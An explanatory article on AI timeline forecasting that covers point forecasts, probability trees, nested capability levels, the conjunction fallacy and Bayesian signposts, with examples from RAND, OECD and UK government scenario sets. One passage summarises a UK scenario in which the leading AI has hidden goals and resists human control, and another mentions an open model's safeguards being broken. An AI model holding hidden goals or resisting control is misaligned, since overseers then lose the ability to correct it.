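# Scenario Forecasts of AI Timelines: Signposts, Dated Periods and Scoring

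## What scenario forecasts of AI timelines are

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. People usually quote a single year, most often for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the economically valuable work people do. A full timeline is a probability distribution over dates, which gives the chance that the event has happened by 2028, by 2030, by 2050 and so on. A scenario is a connected account of how events could unfold, with causes and an order. A scenario forecast is a scenario offered as a prediction, with dates or probabilities that other people can check. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025.

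For a long time, forecasts of AGI gave little reason for trust. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it). They mention an analysis of a small set of past predictions, in which forecasters tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the forecast. That distance has since shrunk. On Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

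### What a single date leaves out

A forecast of "2033" first needs to state what will happen that year. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The respondents gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047, and even odds that all occupations would become fully automatable by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues list this gap among the framing effects that trouble expert surveys.

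Even forecasters who agree on what kind of AI they are predicting may be dating any of three successive events: the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; products and workplaces adopt it; and its effects appear in productivity, employment or national security. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so AI may not repeat that delay. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

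A date also doesn't show how AI is expected to progress until then. Two people might both say 2033, but one expects steady improvement, while the other expects modest progress until AI systems can do most AI research, and then several years' worth of progress in a few months. The second person expects to have far less time to react once the change is obvious. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

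A forecast that gives only a date, such as 2033, includes no earlier events to check it against. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) argued that AI timelines lose value because they so often concern abstract, poorly defined notions. They wanted targets that people can judge objectively, that are likely to come about soon, and that indicate progress in a way that is useful to decision makers. They cite chess as a success. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Russell and Norvig had thirty years of data on a measure of playing strength that everyone accepted, and no such measure exists for AGI.

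### One forecast in four forms

People regularly confuse four kinds of statement about the future, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. In this example, the target is met when an AI system has kept the complete books of a 200-person firm for a year, with no human bookkeeper, and an outside auditor finds no more errors than in the accounts of similar firms.

A point forecast gives a single date, such as "An AI will pass the audit in 2030." It is easy to remember, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. It is also ambiguous, because the date may be the median, with even chances of the event coming earlier or later, or the mode, the single most likely date. When a forecaster thinks an event could come soon but could also take decades, the mode is earlier than the median. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out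 that *AI 2027* was a modal forecast, though many people would take the date in its title for a median.

A timeline in the strict sense is a probability distribution over dates, such as "25% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030, 75% by the end of 2035, 90% by the end of 2050, and 10% for later or never." The last item needs care because forecasters often report it separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey on a demanding version of AGI. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. On the condition that it does arrive before 2100, the median expert gave 2050 as the median year, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and about 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065, which puts the date with even odds between those two years.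 These figures are rough because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate questions. Quoting "2050" without the condition makes the forecast seem up to fifteen years earlier than it is.

Planners use an exploratory scenario to test plans, without claiming how likely it is. One might read: "Suppose AI bookkeepers arrive suddenly in 2028. Within a year, large firms dismiss most of their accounts staff, and no law establishes who is responsible for a false tax return. What would the tax authority wish it had done in 2026?" If none of this happens, the writer was not wrong. The oil company Shell made this kind of scenario famous.

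A scenario forecast tells a story too, but its writer offers it as a prediction, with a date and a probability for each step: "By June 2027 a large accounting-software company will sell an agent that closes a client's monthly accounts, with a human only signing them off (80%). The humans' corrections will become training data, the agents will improve, and by the end of 2028 an insurer will offer cover for the agents' mistakes (60%, if the first step has happened). With that cover, a firm will let an agent work alone, and it will pass the audit by the end of 2030 (50%, if both earlier steps have happened)."

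Usage of the term "scenario forecasting" varies. The OTexts textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting* uses it for sets of stories, typically a best, a middle and a worst case. Each story may be improbable, but together they encourage early contingency planning. By the distinction used here, those are mostly exploratory scenarios.

Adding detail to a scenario forecast makes it less probable. Each step added to the bookkeeping story rules out futures that would have fitted a shorter version, and multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives the whole path a chance of about one in four. This is consistent with the distribution's 50% for the end of 2030, since an AI could pass the audit without any insurer being involved. Detail also makes the forecast easier to criticize, because the steps have to agree with one another and with the world as it stands, and each has to follow from a cause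 that someone can dispute. For example, a reader who thinks that corrections from clients will make poor training data knows which step to object to. It helps if the writer also marks which steps rest on evidence and which are guesses, because otherwise people end up arguing over details that nobody was much attached to.

In this example, the insurer's first policy is what forecasters call a signpost, an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that is more likely under some scenarios than under others. The deadlines of June 2027, the end of 2028 and the end of 2030 divide the wait into dated periods, each with a prediction that can be checked. Resolution means settling a question by a rule fixed in advance, which here is the auditor's comparison of errors. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match what happens, so a well-calibrated forecaster's 60% predictions come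 true about 60% of the time. Showing calibration takes many resolved questions, so a single scenario can't do it, and Sarma and colleagues note that there are no resolved forecasts on AGI itself.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Many scenario planners hold that scenarios exist to prepare people and should carry no probabilities. Sarma and colleagues at RAND come close to this view. They observe that governments plan for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11 even when they think it unlikely, and that defence planners do not wait to agree on the odds. The RAND group would treat AGI the same way, choosing plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and for which preparation is lacking, and spending less time debating precise probabilities. One of their reasons is that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows very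 little about whether a given policy would change that chance. Another is that planners drift towards futures that seem both comfortable and likely.

Planners can also argue from the poor record of AI forecasting. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, points out that experts' answers shift with the wording of the question, and that many questions about advanced AI have no reference class (a set of similar past cases from which to take a base rate). One analysis of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that began in 2019 found that the crowd only narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of different questions, rated the crowd more favorably but also found that AI questions tend to be harder than most.

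Forecasters reply that planners learn little from a scenario that cannot be wrong. If 2028 passes without a single AI bookkeeper, the tax authority in the example learns nothing about its picture of AI, because nobody had claimed that the story would come true. Its planners could overestimate or underestimate the pace of change for twenty years and never find out. Forecasters can add that calling a scenario "plausible" is a judgment of probability, but nobody can score it because it has no number.

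Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, for testing strategies across several futures and finding out which questions are worth forecasting. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most will work in some and fail in others. The group concedes that choosing a strategy then requires someone to decide which set of scenarios is more likely.

The number of scenarios grows quickly as factors are added. Three possible dates for AGI (about five years away, about twenty, or no AGI in view) and three levels of difficulty in making AI safe combine into nine scenarios. A patient team can think through all nine, and should, because the factors interact. For example, a planner who generally prefers slow progress might prefer fast progress if safety turns out to be easy. But researchers who listed 14 factors arrived at 15,116,544 combinations. To reduce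 these to four scenarios, they surveyed experts for forecasts of each factor and used a computer to find clusters. This selection reintroduced judgments of likelihood, so the four scenarios predict the future only as well as those experts do.

The rule against stating probabilities works best for an organisation that can afford a plan for every scenario, or that has found one plan good enough for all of them. A defence ministry may sometimes be in that position, but a small safety institute with one budget is not. Its staff will still act on some probabilities even if they decline to state them. Sarma and colleagues do not hold to the rule strictly. They also ask for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another occurs, and for observable triggers at which governments would revise the assumptions behind long timelines.

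### The present spread of timelines

AI timeline forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond, and some have moved by a year or more within months. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts regularly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The group uses this term for an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a more advanced milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher",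 would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

| Who, and when | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| The same | AI surpasses top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
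| Metaculus, early 2026 (Sarma and colleagues) | The site's own criteria for AGI, a lower bar than many definitions | Median about 2033 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, same survey | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
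| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Unaided machines outperform humans in every possible task | Median 2047 |
| The same | All occupations become fully automatable | Median 2116 |

Differing definitions explain some of this spread, but they cannot explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel. The project's second milestone requires more skill than the panel's AGI does (top experts, against the 90th percentile), yet its forecasters expect it some two decades sooner. The panel's additional requirements, a cost limit and agreement among the panelists, seem too small to explain the difference. Timing may explain part of it, since the panel answered in the spring. The November revision relied mainly on a new estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical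 rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

That is limited evidence for so large a revision. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published hastily and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions. Their forecast also assumes no large, deliberate slowdown in AI development, although they urge companies and governments to bring one about.

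The slower forecasts have a weakness too. On questions that have begun to resolve, progress has tended to be faster than forecast. In the same spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's task-completion time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. For 80% success, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the best system to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd, who sits on the panel, reviewed 18 months of such forecasts, including his own, and found most too slow. How far that should move anyone's date for AGI depends on how closely software tasks and mathematics benchmarks track the ability to do everything else, and the people in the table disagree about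 that.

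## Nested scenarios and their probabilities

Forecasters who disagree this widely can compare their views piece by piece if they use nested scenarios, in which detailed scenarios are special cases of broader ones. For example, "AI progress speeds up by the end of 2030 because AI systems do most AI research" is a special case of "AI progress speeds up by the end of 2030". Anyone who gives the broader scenario a 30% chance cannot give the detailed one more than 30%.

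Scenarios can nest as a tree or as a ladder. In a tree, a broad trajectory splits into branches, which can split again. In a ladder, each level of capability includes the level below. An AI that can do 99% of the tasks people are paid for can also do 90% of them, so the 99% level cannot arrive before the 90% level.

### The arithmetic of a tree

At every split in a tree, the branches must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, if necessary with a branch for "anything else". Their probabilities then add up to one. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on the steps before.

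Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI progress speeds up markedly by the end of 2030. If it does, she gives a 50% chance that the main cause is AI systems doing AI research. If both happen, she gives a 40% chance that one developer is at least a year ahead of all the others. The whole path has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6%. Her full tree might look like this:

| Situation at the end of 2030 | Calculation | Probability |
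|---|---|---|
| Progress has slowed | 0.3 | 30% |
| Progress has continued at about the same rate | 0.4 | 40% |
| Progress has sped up, mainly for some other reason | 0.3 × 0.5 | 15% |
| AI research by AI has sped it up, and no developer is a year ahead | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 9% |
| AI research by AI has sped it up, and one developer is a year ahead | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 6% |

The 40% applies only if AI systems are already speeding up their own development. The same forecaster might give a one-year lead only a 15% chance overall, because rivals usually catch up quickly. If she multiplied by 15% instead of 40%, she would get about 2%, little more than a third of the right answer.

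A scenario's probability falls quickly as details are added. If a scenario has eight independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all eight come true is 0.8^8, or about 17%. On average, though, 6.4 of the eight would come true, so a scenario that is probably wrong about at least one detail can still be right about most of them.

Details in a real scenario are rarely independent, because the writer chose them to fit together. If the first of eight details has an 80% chance, and each later one has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 56% chance. A coherent story is therefore more probable than multiplying the details' separate probabilities suggests, though it can never be more probable than its least likely detail.

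### Levels of capability as a ladder

On a ladder of levels, the probability that a higher level has arrived by a given year cannot exceed the probability that a lower one has. The median date for the higher level therefore cannot be earlier than the median date for the lower one.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They defined transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, but did not use the term in the questionnaire. They asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people were then paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. For 90% and 99%, they asked once about many systems that might each be specialised and once about a single broadly capable system. The table gives the number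 of years within which respondents thought each level had a 50% chance of being reached.

| Level | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, many systems together | 10 years | 22 years |
| 90% of tasks, many systems together | 25 years | 65 years |
| 90% of tasks, one broad system | 32.5 years | 61 years |
| 99% of tasks, many systems together | 50 years | 78 years |
| 99% of tasks, one broad system | 50 years | 106 years |

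The medians run from 2028 to 2068 in a logically consistent order, but the mean date for a single system that does 90% of tasks is four years earlier than the mean for a collection of systems that does 90%. That order is impossible, because one such system would meet the looser standard by itself. Extreme answers may explain the error. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the averages. Someone who answered "2,000 years" for the collection and "never" for the single system would have added about 12 years to the collection's mean and nothing to the single system's.

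These five levels are not all nested. A broad system that does 90% of tasks could come before or after a collection of specialised systems that does 99%, because neither implies the other. It's worth checking whether one level implies the other in every pair before using the rule.

Subtracting the probabilities of nested scenarios for a given year gives probabilities for scenarios that exclude one another, and these add up to one. For 2043, 25 years after the survey, the median answers gave a chance of a little under 90% that many systems together could do at least 50% of tasks, 50% that they could do at least 90%, and 10% that they could do at least 99%. Subtraction then gives a little over 10% for AI that can do less than half of tasks, a little under 40% for AI that can do between 50% and 90%, and 40% for AI that can do at least 90% but not yet 99%. The remaining 10% is for AI that can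 do at least 99%. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

People who answer such questions separately often break the order without noticing. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, for example, there was a 69-year gap between the forecasts for machines that beat humans at every task and for the automation of all occupations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report a similar gap of 75 years in a 2016 survey. A forecaster who sees the levels side by side has a chance to catch the conflict and decide which answer to change.

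### Three published sets

Governments and think tanks have published several sets of tree-shaped AI scenarios, though the writers seldom follow the rules for assigning probabilities to a tree. Three of these sets look ahead to about 2030. The UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) as a tool for policymakers across the British government. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *The future of AI*. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

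| Set | Structure | Do the branches exclude one another? | Do they cover the possibilities? | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | 3 trajectories, 5 scenarios | No, as its writers say | No | Outside the scope |
| Centre for Future Generations | 5 scenarios, 10 endings | Mostly, once the stories have split | No | Considered, then dropped |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 4 trajectories, 8 variants | Not strictly | No, as its writers say | None |

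The British set groups its five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. Progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and takes off in "Take-Off". The method dates from 2023, when officials chose five uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. They checked each outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that did not make sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science added worker displacement as a sixth uncertainty, rewrote all the scenarios and scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. Take-Off, for example, scores 5 for AI capability and 1 for security.

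The three trajectories cover nearly all the possibilities. They omit a complete stall, because even a capability score of 1 stands for AI substantially better than today's. The five scenarios leave larger gaps. In the only take-off scenario, the leading AI has hidden goals and resists human control, so no scenario covers a take-off in which AI stays under control. A reader who gives a take-off a 20% chance and divides all her probability among the five scenarios therefore puts 20% on AI with hidden goals, without considering how likely hidden goals are.

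The Government Office for Science does not intend its scenarios to be used this way. It expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, or to move from one to another. The scenarios also leave out intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against each one. A probability for any one scenario would therefore be conditional on the government not intervening, whereas most people want a probability that allows for intervention.

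The Department of Health and Social Care treated high AI capability as a given and worked only with the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. That may be sensible for a health service whose main question is how to deploy and govern AI. But it leaves out the whole slowdown branch, and because the scenarios have no probabilities, the department doesn't have to say whether it considers that branch unlikely or just less important.

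The Centre for Future Generations presents its five scenarios through two variables: whether automated research makes AI improve fast or progress is gradual, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. These variables give only four combinations, so they cannot by themselves account for all five scenarios. The Centre says its team began with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which would either happen or not, giving 512 combinations. The team first discarded pairs and triplets of outcomes that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then grouped what remained into about ten storylines.

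The team chose the nine factors to be as independent as possible, but some depend on others. For example, it ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. A forecaster who gave the arms race a 30% chance and automated research a 50% chance, and treated them as independent, would give that excluded combination a 15% chance. Forecasters therefore need conditional probabilities for a set like this.

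Several of the stories share their early chapters and then split at an event, which makes the tree easy to see. In the "Plateau" scenario, a fictional company, FrontierAI, begins a huge training run in early 2027, with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains and AI shares collapse, but cheap, useful AI spreads anyway. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. By December 2027, a research collective has broken the rival model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

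The two endings exclude each other, because the run cannot both succeed and disappoint. But they do not cover every possibility, since the run could succeed and the safeguards could hold. The Centre for Future Generations says it left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse for policy relevance, not because they were unlikely. This is reasonable in a set of scenarios meant to prepare governments for trouble, but it would be a serious error in a forecast, because omitting a branch also omits its probability.

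The centre considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, preferring to help policymakers understand each future and the decisions that could lead there. Without likelihoods, readers could miss that "Take-off", the fastest and most extreme-looking scenario, matched forecasters' expectations on one measure. To describe how far AI had automated AI research, the team estimated scores for each scenario on RE-Bench, a test of seven machine-learning research tasks on which 1 matches a strong reference solution. Its estimate for "Take-off" at the end of 2025 was 1.21, which was also the median forecast on Metaculus.

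Hobbs and colleagues describe four trajectories, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and give each one two variants. Their set includes a complete stall, which the British set lacks. The two variants of accelerating progress, AGI and superintelligence, are nested, since superintelligence scores at least as high as AGI on all nine of the OECD's measures of ability. The researchers warn that the set is not exhaustive, and that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. It isn't clear which trajectory that path would belong to. Defining the scenarios by what AI can do on a fixed date, instead of by how fast it has been improving, would remove the overlap.

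Unlike most scenario writers, they attach figures to each trajectory. For software engineering, they estimate the task-completion time horizon at 50% success in mid-2030:

| Trajectory | Assumption | Horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | It doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | It keeps doubling at the same rate | 24 days |
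| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over a month |

These estimates used information up to October 2025. By February 2026, when the paper appeared, METR's measurement had reached 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science. AI had already passed the level at which it was supposed to stall until 2030. Progress could still stall at a higher level, but a forecaster who had assigned probability to the stall as described would have had to move that probability to the other branches.

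The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected performance in 2030 to match slowing or continuing progress, though they all found a wide range of outcomes plausible. The researchers judged the uncertainty too great to turn these views into likelihoods. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe*, which looks three years ahead, does include a chapter on drivers and probabilities.

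### How vivid detail inflates belief

When writers leave out probabilities, readers supply their own, and experiments suggest that detailed stories distort those estimates. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known evidence in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked 115 professional analysts about events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would also completely suspend relations.

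The average estimate (a geometric mean) was about 0.14% for the suspension alone and about 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because every future with both events also includes the suspension. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it. Tversky and Kahneman called the error of rating the combination as more likely the conjunction fallacy. A scenario writer who adds a cause at every step gives readers many chances to make this error.

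Dividing a possibility into parts can have a similar effect. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description A has support s(A), roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Unpacking A into its parts reminds people of cases they had overlooked, so the parts together tend to have more support than A as a whole.

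Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. The students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58% on average. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. Natural causes account for about nine in ten American deaths, so unpacking made the students' estimates more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones.

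Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades, describes scenario exercises he ran with some of them in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Participants judged the chances of various futures for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan. They then worked through scenarios that split those futures into finer branches. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures that covered every outcome added up to well over one. The effect was strongest among eclectic thinkers, whom Tetlock called foxes. They seem to have found something believable in nearly every branch, although they were the better forecasters in his main study.

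Tetlock's result is the most troubling of these for scenario forecasting, because his participants did much the same thing as readers of a scenario set. It suggests that scenarios can harm the judgment of the people who take them seriously. But none of this research concerned AI timelines, and an experiment in which people estimate a probability once, without seeing the alternatives, is weak evidence about forecasters who have to publish a consistent set.

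### Keeping the detail and correcting the numbers

Detail is still useful because it exposes contradictions that are easy to miss in a vague forecast. The British officials started with 32 combinations of outcomes and found that 19 were too inconsistent to keep. They could not have found these inconsistencies by considering AI capability, security and geopolitics one at a time. Writing a story year by year is an even stricter test, since each year has to start from where the previous one ended.

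Detail also lets other people check a scenario. "Open models become powerful" is too vague to check, but the Centre for Future Generations specified that anyone can obtain at least one model trained with more than 10^27 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The 4-hour ceiling in the OECD paper was useful because events could contradict it so soon.

A forecaster can correct the numbers by requiring the branches at each split to add up to 100%. Suppose that, after reading a set of stories, someone gives a slowdown 40%, continued progress 50% and a take-off 40%, for a total of 130%. Dividing each by 1.3 gives about 31%, 38% and 31%. The numbers are now consistent, but if the take-off story was the most gripping, its share is probably still too high.

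Working from the top down is safer. The forecaster first divides the probability among the broad trajectories, preferably before reading any stories, and then divides each trajectory's share among its branches. A vivid branch can then gain probability only if other branches of the same trajectory lose some. This also rules out the mistake about Poland, because no branch can receive more probability than its trajectory. If a story reveals a possibility the forecaster had overlooked, she can raise the trajectory's total, but she has to say which other trajectory she is lowering.

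The number of scenarios of each kind can also mislead readers about probability. A reader who treats the five British scenarios as equally likely gives 40% to a slowdown, 40% to continued progress and 20% to a take-off. Those percentages only reflect the writers' choice to produce one take-off scenario and two of each other kind.

A forecaster should also attach the probability to the group of futures a story represents, rather than to the story itself, and present the story as one example from that group. The hacking story has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, down to the month in which the safeguards fail. The chance that freely available AI leads to large-scale cybercrime is far higher, and it is the one a planner needs.

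### Why the most likely path can miss the median date

A forecaster who writes only one story will often choose the most likely path, which, like the mode of a distribution, can end well before the median date. Suppose this time that the AI bookkeeper's three steps (closing the monthly accounts, getting insurance and passing the audit) are certain to happen, one after another, but their timing is uncertain. Each step independently takes one year with 60% probability or four years with 40% probability.

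On the most likely path, every step takes one year and the AI passes the audit after three years. This path has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Each path with one slow step has a probability of about 14%, but any of the three steps could be the slow one, so the three paths together have a probability of about 43%.

| Slow steps | Total time | Probability | Chance of success by then |
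|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 22% | 22% |
| One | 6 years | 43% | 65% |
| Two | 9 years | 29% | 94% |
| Three | 12 years | 6% | 100% |

The median is therefore six years, twice the length of the most likely path. The forecaster correctly chose the likeliest delay at every step, but the chance that at least one step would be slow was 78%. The same caution applies to *AI 2027*, which followed a single detailed path.

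A scenario written to end on a forecaster's median date can even describe the path she considers least likely. Suppose she gives a 45% chance that AGI arrives in 2028 through automated research, a 10% chance that it arrives in 2033 through steady progress, and a 45% chance that it arrives after 2045, once researchers have found a new approach. Her median is 2033, because the cumulative probability passes 50% in that year.

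The most likely path also depends on how finely the writer divides the tree. If this forecaster splits the 2028 branch into three equally likely versions, according to which company gets there first, each has a 15% chance. The undivided branch after 2045 then becomes the most likely path, although her forecast of the dates, with its median of 2033, has not changed. A writer who calls a scenario "the most likely" should therefore say what the alternatives were and publish the full distribution of dates beside the story.

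## What makes a signpost informative

Once a forecaster has given each scenario a probability, she needs a rule for revising those numbers as events come in. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, provides one. For a scenario S and an observation E:

P(S | E) = P(S) × P(E | S) / P(E)

Here P(S) is the probability of the scenario before the observation, P(E | S) is the probability of the observation if the scenario is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the observation. She finds P(E) by multiplying P(S) by P(E | S) for every scenario and adding the results.

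Observing a signpost E changes a forecaster's probabilities only if P(E | S), the chance of E under scenario S, differs between scenarios. The ratio of these chances under two scenarios is the likelihood ratio, which measures the signpost's diagnosticity, or how strongly it separates the two scenarios.

### Working through an example

Suppose a forecaster gives slow AI progress a 30% chance, continued progress at today's rate 50%, and fast progress 20%. Her signpost is that an insurer offers cover for AI bookkeepers' mistakes by the end of 2028. She gives this a 10% chance under slow progress, 40% under continued progress and 80% under fast progress, and an insurer then offers the cover by that date.

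| Scenario | Probability before | Chance of cover | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Continued | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The products add up to 0.39, and dividing each by 0.39 gives the last column. The probability of fast progress has doubled, and slow progress is now very unlikely. The likelihood ratio between fast and slow progress is 8, but between fast and continued progress it is only 2. If she mainly wants to distinguish fast from continued progress, she needs a different signpost.

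Suppose she had instead watched for a large accounting-software company to advertise an AI bookkeeper by the end of 2027. She gives this a 70% chance under slow progress, 80% under continued progress and 90% under fast progress. When the advertisement appears, her probabilities move to about 27%, 51% and 23%. It barely changes her forecast because she expected it in every scenario, though the launch might get a lot of press coverage.

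If the deadline passed with no advertisement, she would learn more. Her probability of slow progress would rise to 43%, and her probability of fast progress would fall to 10%. An event that nearly everyone expects can be a useful signpost when it fails to happen, although the chance of that here is only 21%.

Rare events have the opposite problem. A signpost with a 1% chance under slow progress and an 8% chance under fast progress has the same likelihood ratio as the insurance policy, but she will probably never see it. Methods for eliciting signposts from experts therefore select for events that are both diagnostic and reasonably likely.

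All these likelihoods are judgments. A colleague who starts from the same probabilities, but gives the insurance policy only a 50% chance under fast progress, would end up at 30% for fast progress instead of 41%. It helps if both forecasters write down their likelihoods before the event, because afterwards almost anything can seem to fit a favourite scenario.

### Two signposts with one cause

Suppose another insurer offers similar cover a month later. If the forecaster applies the same three likelihoods again, fast progress rises from 41% to 61%. But insurers copy one another. If a rival would have followed within weeks under any scenario, the new policy has a likelihood ratio of 1, and fast progress should stay at 41%. For two observations A and B, the correct formula is:

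P(A and B | S) = P(A | S) × P(B | A, S)

The last term is the chance of seeing B in that scenario once A has happened. Using P(B | S) instead counts the shared cause twice.

Something similar happened with two real measures in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single index of capability. The best score on that index began growing about 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's task-completion time horizon began growing about 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If reasoning models caused both changes, they are one piece of evidence for fast progress, measured twice. Two measures still help, because a fault in one is less likely to explain a change that appears in both.

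Sarma and colleagues at RAND point out that the companies investing most in AI are often the ones that predict AGI soonest. Anyone who treats a company's spending and its chief executive's timeline as separate signposts may therefore be counting the same belief twice.

### Trends, milestones and triggers

METR's time horizon also helps distinguish signposts from trends, milestones and triggers. A trend is a series of measurements, such as the doubling of the horizon about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A milestone is a point along the way, such as the first AI that can complete a week-long task by itself. Unless some scenarios rule a milestone out, it doesn't help tell them apart, because AI would eventually reach it in all of them.

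Adding a date can turn a milestone into a signpost. Sarma and colleagues estimate that AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s if the long-run trend holds, but by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration persists. Agents are therefore much more likely to reach this milestone by early 2027 in a scenario where the acceleration continues.

A trigger is a signpost value at which someone has agreed in advance to act or reassess. Its usefulness depends on how well the signpost distinguishes between scenarios and on how expensive or disruptive the response would be. Weak evidence may justify calling a meeting but not shutting down a data centre. Planners also need enough warning time, the interval between a signpost and the event it signals.

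### RAND's cruxes and indicators

Sarma and colleagues look for signposts by asking why experts disagree. They identify three cruxes, questions whose answers lead to different timelines. The capability crux is whether today's methods can reach AGI with more computing power and data or researchers need fundamentally new methods. The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would transform the economy. The takeoff crux is how quickly AI would keep improving after matching humans on key cognitive tasks, and whether outsiders would notice in time to respond.

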